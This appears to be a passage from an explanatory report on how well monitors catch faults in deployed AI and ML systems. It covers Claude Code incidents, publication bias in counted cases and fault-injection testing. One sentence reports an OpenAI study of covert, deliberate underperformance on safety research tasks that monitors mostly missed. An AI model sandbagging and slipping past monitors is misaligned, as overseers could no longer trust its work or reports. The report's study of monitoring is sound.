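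Anthropic promised to have more employees use the same version of Claude Code as customers, to test every change to its instructions on a broad set of evaluations, and to release risky changes gradually. It also ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the problems. The reviewer found the deletion bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which changes were faulty and didn't report how often the reviewer wrongly flags harmless ones.

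OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes another hidden decline. The company's monitors mostly missed it, but a comparison of matched tasks later revealed it.

### Which failures become public?

In all these cases except LinkedIn's, people noticed the problem before a monitor did, or a separate study exposed it. Faults that engineers fix quickly rarely appear among such cases or among the public incidents that Bajaj counted, so this pattern doesn't show that monitors rarely work.

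Published cases can understate how often monitors catch faults. Suppose a company has 100 faults in a year, and its monitors catch 90 of them before customers notice. The company publishes one of those 90 as a success story, and has to explain in public five of the ten that reach customers. A reader who counts the published cases will find that monitors caught one in six, or 17%, when the true figure is 90%.

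The published cases also leave out failures that nobody noticed, which biases the count the other way. LinkedIn's researchers chose their two examples as "success stories", and companies have even less reason to describe a missed failure on their product websites. So we can't estimate even a rough detection rate from these cases.

They also come from an unusual group of products. Claude and ChatGPT have millions of users who see the answers directly and compare their experiences online. A loan applicant sees one decision and can't tell whether the model has become worse since last month. Likewise, the bank can't count on its customers to find a faulty fraud model. Even with Claude Code, according to a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ, people notice a drop in quality when they use the tool themselves, but in an automated process it may stay hidden until several steps later.

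The companies' own accounts also deserve some caution, since the companies choose what to include. Outside pressure can make them say more. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison called OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed (Willison, 2025). These reports are still useful for learning how monitoring fails, because a company has little to gain from falsely admitting that it ignored its testers or ran too narrow a set of evaluations.

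An organisation can get better evidence from its own records. For every fault, including those it caught early, it can record when the fault began, who or what detected it, and when someone fixed it. Over a few years, these records would show which monitors find real problems and which only create extra work, though they would leave out faults nobody has found.

Deliberately creating faults avoids that gap because the organisation knows how many there are. Naveed and colleagues recommend this for testing whether monitors can find the cause of a problem as well as detect it. They suggest including combinations of faults in different parts of the system and measuring how long people take to respond to an alarm.

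The bank could run a copy of its fraud system on recent payments and insert 20 faults over a year, without telling the team that handles the alarms. The faults might include converting some amounts to cents, deleting the merchant codes from a few hundred payments, and restoring an old threshold. If the team found 16 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault the bank had thought to insert.
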